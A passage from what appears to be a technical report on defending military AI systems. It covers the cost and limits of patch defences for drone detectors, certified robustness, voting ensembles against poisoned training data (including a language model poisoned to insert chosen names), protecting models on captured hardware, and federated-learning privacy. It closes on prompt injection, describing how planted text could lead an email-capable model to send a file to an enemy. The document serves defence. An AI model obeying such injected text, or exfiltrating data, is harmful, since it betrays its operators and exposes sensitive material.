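| Local smoothing (LGS) | 1.1 | 16 ms | 0.3 m | 47.2% | 52% | 65% |
| Patch masking (SAC) | 5.6 | 79 ms | 1.6 m | 55.8% | 73% | 64% |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 94 ms | 1.9 m | 53.7% | 75% | 90% |
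| AdROD, ten detectors | 13.1 | 185 ms | 3.7 m | 54.1% | 20% | 25% |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 1.36 s | 27 m | 55.7% | 65% | 91% |

ObjectSeeker covers one part of the image after another and reruns the detector each time, which makes it by far the slowest defence. It gave no protection against this car patch because it works poorly when the patch lies on the object itself, as a patch on a vehicle's roof does.

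In the earlier safe-speed example, a delay of 0.2 seconds lowered the drone's speed by only 6%. AdROD's 185 milliseconds is close to that delay, but ObjectSeeker's delay would lower the speed by more than a third.

The multiples depend heavily on the software implementation. Local smoothing adds about 1.4 milliseconds here, but it took 0.83 seconds per image in Zheng and colleagues' comparison of patch defences. SAC was about twenty times faster than smoothing in that comparison, but it is five times slower here. JPEG compression takes most of its time encoding on the CPU, which a module with a dedicated encoder could probably reduce.

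### Turning the ensemble on when needed

AdROD's on-demand mode normally runs only the ordinary detector and a tracker that predicts where each object should appear in the next frame. An object that drives away or passes behind something usually shrinks or becomes partly hidden first. If a tracked object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the software runs the ensemble's generated detectors one at a time until they have found all the missing objects.

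Without an attack, this mode takes 1.03 passes per frame and runs at 68.7 frames per second. Under attack it averages 5.08 passes and 13.9 frames per second, which means between three and four generated detectors per frame. That average meets the 100-millisecond deadline that Wu and colleagues use for driving, but a frame that needs all ten detectors takes about 185 milliseconds. An enemy who can keep triggering the ensemble can also slow the system down, which is a latency attack, so an engineer has to choose a computer that can cope with the slower rate.

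Running the ensemble for less time reduces protection only slightly. On the private road, the average attack success rate was 5.8%, compared with 2.5% when the ensemble ran all the time. Activating it after one missing frame lowered the rate to 3.3%, but ordinary detection errors then triggered the ensemble constantly. Waiting for five missing frames raised the rate to 7.9%.

The main gap is an object that the detector never found before the attack took effect. With no track to lose, nothing activates the ensemble. This could be common for a drone searching for hidden vehicles, since the crew will normally have put the patch in place before the drone arrives. In the study by Shrestha and colleagues, one simulated patch rarely worked from above 50 metres but often did below 30. A drone that descends towards a vehicle may therefore detect it before the patch starts to work, but a drone patrolling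 at 25 metres is already low enough for the patch to hide the vehicle.

Wu and colleagues also suggest running the ensemble periodically. One full check per second would lower the average rate on the Xavier from 68.7 to about 57 frames per second. A drone at 20 m/s could still fly up to 20 metres between checks. Neither mode addresses attacks that create false objects, such as decoys.

In simulated driving tests, the slower mode, which keeps the ensemble always on, did better than the on-demand mode at higher speeds. A car travelling at 20 to 40 km/h approached a stop sign with a patch on it, and the ordinary detector missed more stops as speed increased. With the ensemble always on, the car never missed a stop, even when the simulator limited detection to five frames per second, roughly what the Xavier can manage. The on-demand mode occasionally missed a stop at 40 km/h and missed more when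 detection ran at only five to ten frames per second, because the tracker had too few frames to register the sign before it disappeared. The highest speed tested, 40 km/h (11 m/s), is slower than many drones fly.

### Randomised smoothing

The evidence for AdROD's protection comes from tests, and a new attack could overturn it. Certified defences avoid this problem with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove such a guarantee for a simple procedure that works with any classifier. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

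Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the probability that the classifier gives the top answer on a noisy copy. If *p* is more than one half, no change to the image smaller than the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the most probable answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

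The guarantee holds because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the classifier's answers have to stay the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that a shift of size *s* can lower the top answer's probability at worst to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right)$$

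This falls to one half when *s* equals *R*. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works or how the attacker chose the change.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the software estimates a lower limit from *n* noisy copies of the input. In the best case the network gives the same answer for all *n*, and the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/*n*). The table assumes noise of 0.25 and passes run one after another at the Xavier's 14 milliseconds each.

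| Passes | Lower limit on *p* | Certified radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 | 1.4 s |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 14 s |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | 23 minutes |

Running a thousand times as many passes makes the certified radius only two and a half times as large. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 passes on a desktop graphics card. Processing copies in batches on a faster GPU greatly reduces the time.

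Even the largest of these radii is small. A radius of 1 covers changing 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each. The usual attack in adversarial training research can change every pixel by 8 levels, a distance of about 12 for a colour image 224 pixels across. A printed patch can change the image by a much larger distance still, so this guarantee barely applies to patches.

More noise enlarges the guaranteed radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 67% with noise of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size, was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

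### Certifying offline, predicting in the field

Engineers can run the 100,000 passes in a data centre, where they certify a set of test images to find out how often the guarantee holds. The drone can use fewer passes because it only has to classify the image. With 100 passes, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds on the desktop card and were right 65% of the time. On the Xavier, 100 passes would take 1.4 seconds unless it could process them in batches.

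Fewer passes also make the result less certain, so the software declines to answer more often. It abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead, which happened on 12% of images with 100 passes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change just under the certified radius, which leaves the correct answer most probable but shrinks its lead so much that the software keeps abstaining. This may cause a drone to lose its target, just as a wrong answer may.

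*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) tries to provide certificates in the field with a single pass. It runs the 10,000 noisy passes in advance on the training images, then trains a second network to predict the results from the clean image. It compares that network's predictions with real results on a separate set of images and subtracts a safety margin. On four sets of small images, certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of the full procedure.

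The savings offset the preparation after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or 33 to 67 minutes of video at 25 frames per second. Compared with methods that stop sampling early on easy images, the break-even point is 180,000 to 210,000 images. The main comparison uses a confidence level of only 75%, so up to a quarter of the radii could be too large.

A bigger problem for military use is that the guarantee assumes images in the field resemble those used to set the safety margin. New terrain or camouflage could break that assumption, and a deliberate attack certainly can. The second network is an ordinary one, so an attacker can search for an image on which its prediction is badly wrong. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring and recalibration when conditions change, but neither would stop such an attack.

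### Certified defences against patches

Guarantees against patches rely on covering the patch. If a defender knows its maximum size, a fixed set of masks can ensure that at least one of them hides it completely, wherever it is. For an image *L* pixels across, square masks *M* pixels across and a patch *s* pixels across, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, calculate the number of masks as

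$$n = \left\lceil \frac{L}{M-s} \right\rceil^2$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch that covers 2% of a 224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. Masks 70 pixels wide would then require 36 positions, and masks 48 pixels wide would require 196. Larger masks save passes but hide more of the object.

PatchCleanser, an earlier method that serves as the standard for comparison, uses the masks in two rounds:

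1. Run the classifier on *n* copies of the image, each with one mask.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. If they disagree, take each copy that differs from the majority and add every second mask in turn. If its answer never changes, return it.
4. If no copy passes this test, return the majority answer from the first round.

If the classifier would be right on the clean image under every pair of masks, then when an attacker adds a patch, the copy whose mask hides the patch gives the right answer and keeps giving it under every second mask. A copy that gives a wrong answer cannot keep it under every second mask, because one of those masks will hide the patch and restore the right answer.

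With 36 masks, PatchCleanser normally takes 36 passes on a clean image, or half a second on the Xavier. If the prediction for one masked copy differs from the rest, the number of passes doubles, and the worst case is about 1,300 passes, or 18 seconds. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that strong certified patch defences typically take 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model, though PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by only about one percentage point.

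Other defences avoid the repeated passes by building a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, and a quick calculation can limit their influence. But features based on so little of the image are less informative. PatchGuard, a defence of this type, had an accuracy of 54.6% on unattacked ImageNet images, where standard networks exceed 80%.

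PatchCURE combines the two approaches. It runs the first part of the network once, with narrow features, and repeats only the remaining layers with different features masked. Engineers can choose where to split the network. An earlier split gives higher accuracy and a stronger guarantee but takes longer. The fastest versions run about as fast as an undefended model, and their clean and certified accuracy is 16 to 23 percentage points higher than that of earlier fast defences, but they certify fewer images than the slow versions.

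Lyu and colleagues report a larger advance, a method that uses only one round of masks, so the number of passes grows with *n* instead of *n*². On ImageNet with a 2% patch, its certified accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. But the method covers each possible patch position six times with fairly small masks, which takes about 1,200 passes per image by the paper's formula. PatchCleanser with 36 large masks would usually be much faster.

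The guarantee is also open to doubt. If the answers disagree, the software looks for a class that appears exactly six times, since six masks hide the patch completely. If there is none, it returns the majority answer. But a seventh mask that covers most of the patch could easily restore the right answer too. The right class would then appear seven times, so the software would return the majority answer, which comes from images that still contain the patch and could be wrong.

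As with smoothing, most patch certificates come from offline tests. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) separates producing an answer from certifying it, and uses certification only for evaluation. Masking adds another reason to certify offline, because a certificate requires the classifier to give the same answer for the unmasked image and every masked copy. If a patch has fooled the classifier, the classifier is wrong on the unmasked image and right on the copy that hides the patch, so the software can recover the right answer but cannot certify it.

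*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) overcomes this by stacking up to four masks, which lets the software distinguish images with no patch, one patch or two. On ImageNet, it certified the right answer for 35.1% of images with a patch 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image. The extra masks add many passes, since there are nearly 59,000 ways to choose four masks from 36. Even if the software checked only the combinations that include one suspected position, the roughly 6,500 passes would take a minute and a half on the Xavier. That is fast enough for an analyst at a base to check a single important photograph, but far too slow for navigation or tracking.

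### Ensembles against poisoned training data

Ensembles can also limit the damage from poisoned training data. The defender splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned example can then influence only the model whose part contains it. If the winning class gets *a* votes and the runner-up gets *b*, the result is safe against at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{a-b-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

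changed labels, because each can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The extra 1 allows for an unfavourable tie-break. If 300 of 500 models answer "truck" and 150 answer "tank", an attacker would have to change at least 75 labels to reverse the result.

Using more models allows a larger guarantee, but each model has less data to learn from. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, a study of civilian telephone networks, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 of about 80% with 15 models and about 50% with 500.

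The run with 500 models used over 200 watt-hours more than the run with 15, an increase of just over 10%. The increase is modest because each of the 500 models trained on far fewer pictures. The study gives no energy figure for a single undefended model, so it does not show how much energy the defence adds in total. In the field the difference is much larger, since every model has to run on every image. At 14 milliseconds per pass, 15 models would take 0.2 seconds and 500 would take 7 seconds.

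The 15 models protected against far more poisoning than the guarantee covers. The guarantee extends to at most seven poisoned examples, even when all the models agree, but the attack caused fewer than 1% of its intended errors with up to 15% of the data poisoned, or 7,500 pictures. The protection weakened once 20% of the data was poisoned, and the error rate reached 28% at 40%.

The guarantee is cautious partly because it rests on the assumption that one wrong label is enough to change a model's answer. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many wrong labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest an attacker would need to change enough models' answers to change the vote. Suppose 11 models agree and each needs at least 30 wrong labels before it changes its answer.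 The attacker has to change six of them, so the vote is safe against 179 wrong labels instead of five.

On CIFAR-10, this method certified up to 26.5% more wrong labels with 10 models than the older calculation did with 1,000. At 14 milliseconds per pass, that would cut the time per image from 14 seconds to 0.14 seconds. The exact calculation applies to networks of infinite width and covers attackers who change only labels, not those who also alter the pictures, for example by adding a backdoor trigger.

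Voting can protect language models in a similar way. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10% of the data used to teach a small model which replies people prefer, to make it insert a chosen name or topic into its replies. In one test, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% against 20 models that voted on each piece of text. The model has about a billion parameters, so 20 separate copies at two bytes per parameter would need about 40 gigabytes of memory. A Jetson T5000 could hold them all, but an 8-gigabyte Orin Nano could hold at most four.

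## Protecting models and training data on hardware an enemy may capture

An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may get a copy of the model it runs. The enemy can then test thousands of adversarial patches on a computer before printing one, without the drone's owner noticing. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) warns that if every device in a fleet runs the same model, one theft compromises them all.

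Encryption, trusted execution environments, confidential computing and anti-tamper measures keep a model secret, but they do not stop altered inputs from fooling it. An adversarial patch painted on a truck's roof that hides the truck from a detector works just as well when the detector runs in encrypted memory. Secrecy does make the patch harder to design, because it limits the attacker to black-box methods. A force that has bought only this kind of protection still needs adversarial training or another defence against patches, and those defences do not make a detector harder to copy.

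### Recovered military computers

Ukrainian investigators have read the software of at least one Russian drone. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times report on the Zaporizhzhia gas station strike, the drone's Jetson Orin module had no encryption. Investigators could view the terrain images it carried for navigation, and the code showed what kinds of target it was trained to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) lists propane tanks as one reported category. A defender who knows this can cover the tanks or put out decoys without extracting the model. Neither account describes an attack built from the recovered software.

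Other recovered weapons have revealed what hardware they use, but there is no public sign that anyone extracted a model from them. Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) describes a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin in the V2U, a strike drone that selects its own targets. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) lists the same type of module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. Because so many weapons use this family of modules, a technique for breaking into one may work on others.

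Russia has studied captured equipment too. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* describes how Russian forces took apart a Hornet, an American-made strike drone, but lacked the software that makes it effective. In December 2026, a Russian drone designer claimed to have solved this problem. Миронов (2026), in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, an article from Russian state media, quotes him as saying that his team opened the Hornet's computer, ran it through simulated missions until they understood how it worked, and gained access to its protocols and data libraries. The article offers no evidence beyond his word. If his account is true, the simulator alone would be valuable, because engineers could show the drone as many test images as they like and watch how it reacts.

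Oesch and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access. The weakest can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Others control the device's software, or hold the device and can read its storage and measure its power draw. The strongest have a laboratory where they can open the chip's casing and probe the circuits. A supplier's claim that a model is secure means little unless the supplier specifies which of these attackers it assumed, and how much time and how many captured devices they had.

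### Encrypted storage and verified start-up

Encrypting the model in storage is the protection that reduces performance least. At power-on, the chip decrypts the model into working memory with a key that ordinary software cannot read, and runs it as usual. Verified start-up similarly protects the software. A small program built into the chip checks the digital signature of the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the next until the whole system has started. A version counter prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old signed release with a known flaw.

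These protections slow the system mostly at power-on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an encryption speed of up to 13.9 gigabytes per second for one server processor core. If an embedded processor decrypts at a tenth of that speed, the 250 megabytes of YOLOv3 take 0.18 seconds and a 16-gigabyte language model takes about 12 seconds. Checking signatures adds some time because the chip must read all the software it checks. After that, each frame takes as long as it would without protection. A restart in flight is more serious, since a drone at 14 m/s would travel 160 metres while the language model loaded.

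Verified start-up also slows software changes. A unit that wants to adapt a drone at the front has to either get the new version signed first or hold a signing key that the enemy could capture.

How well encryption protects a captured model depends on where the decryption key is stored. If the key is unprotected in the same storage as the model, an enemy can use it to decrypt the model. For an expendable drone, the operator can load the key just before launch and keep it only in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A wreck with a dead battery then contains the encrypted model but not the key. However, a momentary power failure in flight also erases the key, and a drone that lands intact with its computer running still has the decrypted model in memory.

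FPGAs need one layer of encryption for the file that configures their circuits and another for any model parameters that load separately from external memory. In 2020, an attack called Starbleed broke the first layer on two older families of Xilinx chips, using only the interface through which engineers load the configuration file.

### Trusted execution environments

A model encrypted in storage is still readable while it runs. A trusted execution environment hides part of the working memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. On the Arm processors common in edge devices, the usual version is TrustZone, which divides the chip into a secure side and an ordinary side. The secure side can hold keys, model parameters and the code that uses them.

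Remote attestation can restrict a model to devices running approved software. The device sends a signed measurement of its software to a server, which releases the model's decryption key only if the measurement matches an approved version. A drone can do this before launch and then fly without a radio link.

The main limitation is memory. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) puts the secure memory of small TrustZone microcontrollers at tens of kilobytes. Larger chips have more, but a big model may still have to pass through it in pieces. At the decryption speed assumed above, passing YOLOv3 through secure memory now adds 0.18 seconds to every frame. The detector could not exceed six frames per second even if its calculations took no time.

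Engineers therefore often split the model and protect only some layers, as *Amulet* (2025) describes. Suppose inference normally takes a time *t*. A share *p* of the work moves into the protected area, where it runs *r* times slower because it cannot use the GPU, and each frame requires *n* switches that take a time *s* each. The new time is

$$T = (1-p)\,t + r\,p\,t + n\,s$$

A detector that takes 15 milliseconds without protection would take 31.5 milliseconds if 10% of its work ran ten times slower inside a protected environment and it switched in or out of that environment six times, at half a millisecond per switch. That just meets a 33-millisecond deadline. Moving 20% of the work inside would raise the total to 45 milliseconds and miss the deadline.

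An attacker who controls the ordinary software can read the layers left outside the protected area. DarkneTZ, an early design of this kind, makes it harder to find out which examples a model trained on. But the paper that introduced TEESlice, a later design, showed that attackers can exploit the public model from which a private one was made. Suppose a force fine-tunes a public detector on its own images and hides only the last three layers. An attacker already has the public detector and can copy the exposed layers, so they only have to reconstruct the hidden three. TEESlice separates the public and private parts before training, so that the protected area contains what the force itself added.

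Another design, Slalom, sends the heavy multiplications to an ordinary GPU and checks the answers inside the protected area. This catches false results from the GPU, but the GPU still holds the model's parameters, so an attacker can steal them from it.

VECODI keeps the whole model and its code in ordinary memory, and the secure side blocks other software from that region. On a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a microcontroller board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, which implies that inference took about 1.2 seconds. If the added time is roughly fixed, it would nearly double the running time of a model that takes one millisecond, like the one in the AdvScan tests.

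Kiri and colleagues also limit how many inferences a user may run, so that an attacker cannot copy the model by querying it. This suits a sensor that takes occasional readings, but a drone that analyses 25 frames per second needs 30,000 inferences for a 20-minute flight. A limit high enough for that flight also lets an enemy make 30,000 queries.

Physical attacks are the larger gap in protecting captured equipment. VECODI protects the model if someone copies the board's storage, but it does not cover attackers who measure power use or deliberately induce faults. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of such designs, criticises Arm's TrustZone for not protecting memory. The older attacks CLKSCREW and Plundervolt broke TrustZone and Intel's equivalent, SGX, respectively, by misusing the processor's power controls to cause errors. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing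 Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) considers Arm's newer design, the Confidential Compute Architecture, promising. That study used simulation, so it is weak evidence of speed on a real drone.

### Confidential computing in data centres

A drone's most valuable model can stay on a computer on the ground, but that computer then needs protection. Confidential computing extends the trusted execution environment to data-centre GPUs. The processor encrypts what it sends to the GPU, and GPUs that work together encrypt the traffic between them. This protection rarely takes up enough memory to be a problem. On NVIDIA's B200, it reserves about 0.7 gigabytes of roughly 183.

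The loss of speed varies widely. The table's H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), and its B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid.

| Hardware | Model and task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, several requests at once | 11.5–20.2% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software settings | 35–39% |
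| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned settings | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned settings | 2.8–3.6% |
| Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |

Much of the difference comes from how the software sends work to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection because it passes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a program that imitated one step of a language model using 181 separate commands. Protection raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, and the extra time per command accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds added. When the program bundled all the commands into one, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

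Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds a slowdown that bundling does not remove. This explains the slower training, and why four GPUs slowed down less than eight on the same model.

Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4% to 8% on the H100, which shrank as the GPU processed more inputs at once and as the inputs grew longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200. A ground station that answers one drone at a time should therefore lose a larger percentage than a busy data centre. That loss may still be acceptable, because in the earlier 4G comparison even a 20% loss of throughput would add less than 0.2 seconds to the server's computing time, far less than the upload took over the weak link.

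Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting a low figure. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection resists attack.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip, because it allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and whoever holds the key can read it. The encrypted data consist of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so a simple multiplication becomes a very large calculation. Each operation also adds noise to the result, and the computer must periodically run a long procedure to reduce that noise. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) describes the amount of computation as prohibitive for devices with limited resources.

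Homomorphic encryption has another problem on a drone that a faster chip would not solve. To act on an encrypted result, the drone needs the key, and in the basic scheme the same key decrypts the model. An enemy who captures the drone gets both the key and the model. Keeping the key on the ground avoids this but makes the drone depend on a radio link. The method is better suited to sending secret images to somebody else's computer when the answer is not urgent.

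### Power measurement and anti-tamper hardware

A chip's power draw depends slightly on the numbers it processes. AdvScan uses this to detect attacks, but someone with a captured device and enough recordings may use it to recover keys or model parameters. Masking makes this harder by splitting each sensitive value *x* into two random shares that add up to *x*. Multiplying both shares by a matrix *W* and adding the results gives the right answer,

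$$Wx_1 + Wx_2 = Wx$$

but a measurement of either share alone reveals nothing about *x*. This doubles the multiplications. Other steps take even more work, because the chip cannot process the two shares separately.

Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural-network circuits whose chip area multiplied by running time was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of unmasked circuits. An FPGA with enough spare circuits might keep its speed by using five times as many circuits. Without spare circuits, a detector that takes 15 milliseconds would take about 75 milliseconds. Running the operations in a random order adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the order from power recordings.

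Another option is to change the stored parameters without changing what the network calculates. Take a layer with parameters *W* and *b*, followed by ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and then by a layer with parameters *V*. An engineer can reorder the first layer's outputs with a permutation matrix *P*, scale them with a diagonal matrix *D* of positive numbers, and reverse both changes in the next layer:

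$$W' = DPW, \quad b' = DPb, \quad V' = VP^{\mathsf{T}}D^{-1}$$

If the drone picks new values of *P* and *D* at every start-up, an attacker can no longer average recordings from different starts. Oesch and colleagues leave open whether this adds protection beyond masking and random ordering. Changing the values cannot help against adversarial examples, because the network still gives exactly the same answers.

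Anti-tamper hardware keeps an attacker from reaching the chip. A manufacturer can seal the board in hard resin, wrap it in a mesh of fine wires so that cutting the mesh erases the keys, and add sensors for abnormal voltage or temperature. Covering both sides of a 70-by-45-millimetre module with 5 millimetres of resin takes about 32 cubic centimetres, or 38 grams at a typical density of 1.2 grams per cubic centimetre. By the earlier rule for hovering, the added weight shortens the flight of a 2-kilogram drone by about 3% and of a 300-gram drone by 16%.

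Resin also traps heat. The temperature difference across a layer of thickness *ℓ* and area *A* is

$$\Delta T = \frac{P\,\ell}{k\,A}$$

where *P* is here the heat in watts and *k* is the material's conductivity. If a 25-watt module loses its heat through one resin-covered side, ordinary resin (*k* ≈ 0.2 W/m·K) would need a difference of about 200°C, which would destroy the chip. A heat-conducting resin with a *k* of 1 still needs 40°C. In practice the manufacturer has to run a metal plate from the chip to the outside, which adds weight and gives an attacker a place to start cutting.

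A sealed module is hard to repair. If a connector breaks, a technician has to replace the whole module and load new keys, so units need more spares. This hardly matters for a drone that flies once, but it does for an aircraft that serves for years. Sealing may make a government more willing to export a drone, because the buyer cannot easily extract the model, but the cryptographic parts may need their own licence, and the manufacturer may have to maintain a separate export version.

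Automatic erasure also gives an enemy a new way to disable a system. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can set off a tamper alarm could shut down a satellite at a critical moment. A hard landing might also set off the alarm, disabling a drone that could otherwise have flown again.

### Limiting the damage from a stolen model

Oesch and colleagues expect an attacker with enough resources to extract something from a captured device, and advise making whatever is extracted less useful. One way is to install different models on different drones, so that a patch made against one works less well on the rest. Training the same detector several times is unlikely to be enough, because detectors that differ only in their parameters share many weaknesses, as in the AdROD tests. Models that differ more in design or training data may share fewer weaknesses, but the force then has to train,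 test and update every version. The benefit probably shrinks as the enemy captures more drones.

Hardware locking makes a model work correctly only on a device that holds a secret key. This stops an enemy from simply copying the file to another computer and using it there, but researchers have recovered information about the key of one such scheme, HPNN, from the locked model and its outputs. A hidden mark in each copy can identify which drone a stolen model came from, but only if the owner can examine the stolen copy. Once the owner knows of the theft, it can stop sending that drone updates and cancel its keys, but it cannot get the parameters back.

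### Shared training

Captured or compromised computers can also expose training data. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports growing military interest in drones that learn from the battlefield in real time. In federated learning, each drone trains the model on its own images and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central server. The server averages the changes from all the drones and sends out a new shared model.

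The images stay on the drone, but an update can reveal them. In a gradient inversion attack, someone who sees the update *g* starts with a made-up image *x*′ and label *y*′, calculates the update they would have produced, and adjusts them until the two updates match:

$$\min_{x',\,y'}\; \text{Dist}\big(\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x'),\, y'),\; g\big) + R(x')$$

The term *R* favours realistic images. An enemy who broke into the server could use this to find out what a drone had photographed.

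Differential privacy adds random noise to the updates. In its strictest form, it guarantees that for any two sets of training data *A* and *B* that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible outputs of the training procedure *M*,

$$\Pr[M(A) \in S] \le e^{\lambda}\,\Pr[M(B) \in S]$$

With a small *λ*, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one image, so an attacker can learn very little about that image. A smaller *λ* requires more noise.

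Luo and colleagues measured how much the noise slows training on three small computers. On the Jetson Orin Nano and the TX2, an older Jetson, training took two to three times as long because such hardware generates random numbers slowly. One round of local training on CIFAR-10 took 3.6 and 4.5 seconds without the noise, so the noise would add roughly 4 to 9 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap computer without a GPU suited to training, the same round took 130 seconds and the noise made little difference.

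A drone can train after it lands, so slower training need not affect its flight. The loss of accuracy carries into later flights, because every drone then uses the less accurate model. In a test on recognising spoken commands, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 53.5% with one kind of noise and to 51.0% with another.

SVDefense, the team's own method, treats the update as a matrix and keeps only its *k* largest components instead of adding noise. For a 512-by-512 matrix and a *k* of 50, the drone sends about 51,000 numbers instead of 262,000. The speech model reached 79.9% accuracy, and communication time fell by 24% to 49% across the four tasks. On most tasks the method added little training time because the drone applies it only once per round.

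The method also did well on privacy. When a strong attacker had images similar to the drone's, the reconstructions scored 0.15 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.25 under differential privacy. But those scores apply only to the attacks tested, whereas differential privacy comes with a guarantee against any attack. The choice depends on whether a force can tolerate differential privacy's large loss of accuracy in return for that guarantee.

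Neither method protects the original images on a captured drone, because both change only the update. The drone has to encrypt its images or delete them after training. Neither method defends against adversarial patches either.

Secure aggregation hides each update cryptographically, so that the server can recover only the sum. In a common version, each pair of drones agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel out in the total unless the enemy shoots down one of the pair before it reports. The remaining drones then have to send extra messages to remove the leftover numbers. Hiding the updates also makes poisoning harder to catch, because the server cannot inspect them one by one for doctored updates sent by an enemy from a captured drone.

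## Filters and restrictions on military language models

Most military staff use language models that run in data centres, where an enemy is unlikely to capture the hardware. But the enemy can still write text that those models read. Armed forces can screen a model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or limit what it may read and do. Screening takes computation, refusal training blocks some legitimate work, and limits leave more tasks unfinished.

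### Staff work, intelligence and software agents

GenAI.mil is the US military's portal for commercial language models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. It handles sensitive but unclassified data, and the ChatGPT version supports planning, policy, logistics and administrative work such as travel forms. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports the scale of its use, and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one typical use.

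Intelligence staff can use the same kind of model to translate, sort and summarise more text than they could read. An agent can also use tools to search files, send messages or run programs, and it decides on each step from the results of the last. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents that show the US Army trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.

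### Why malicious text is the characteristic attack

An enemy can plant a prompt injection in a document, email or web page without access to the model or knowledge of its parameters. Intelligence work is especially exposed because much of the material is text the enemy wrote.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which a program ran text typed into a form as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, but that fix is not available for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes current defences as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks one. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, quotes the NCSC as saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate the problem.

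The harm from an injected instruction depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries can at worst produce a false one, which an analyst may not notice, but a model with access to email may email a file to the enemy.

### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

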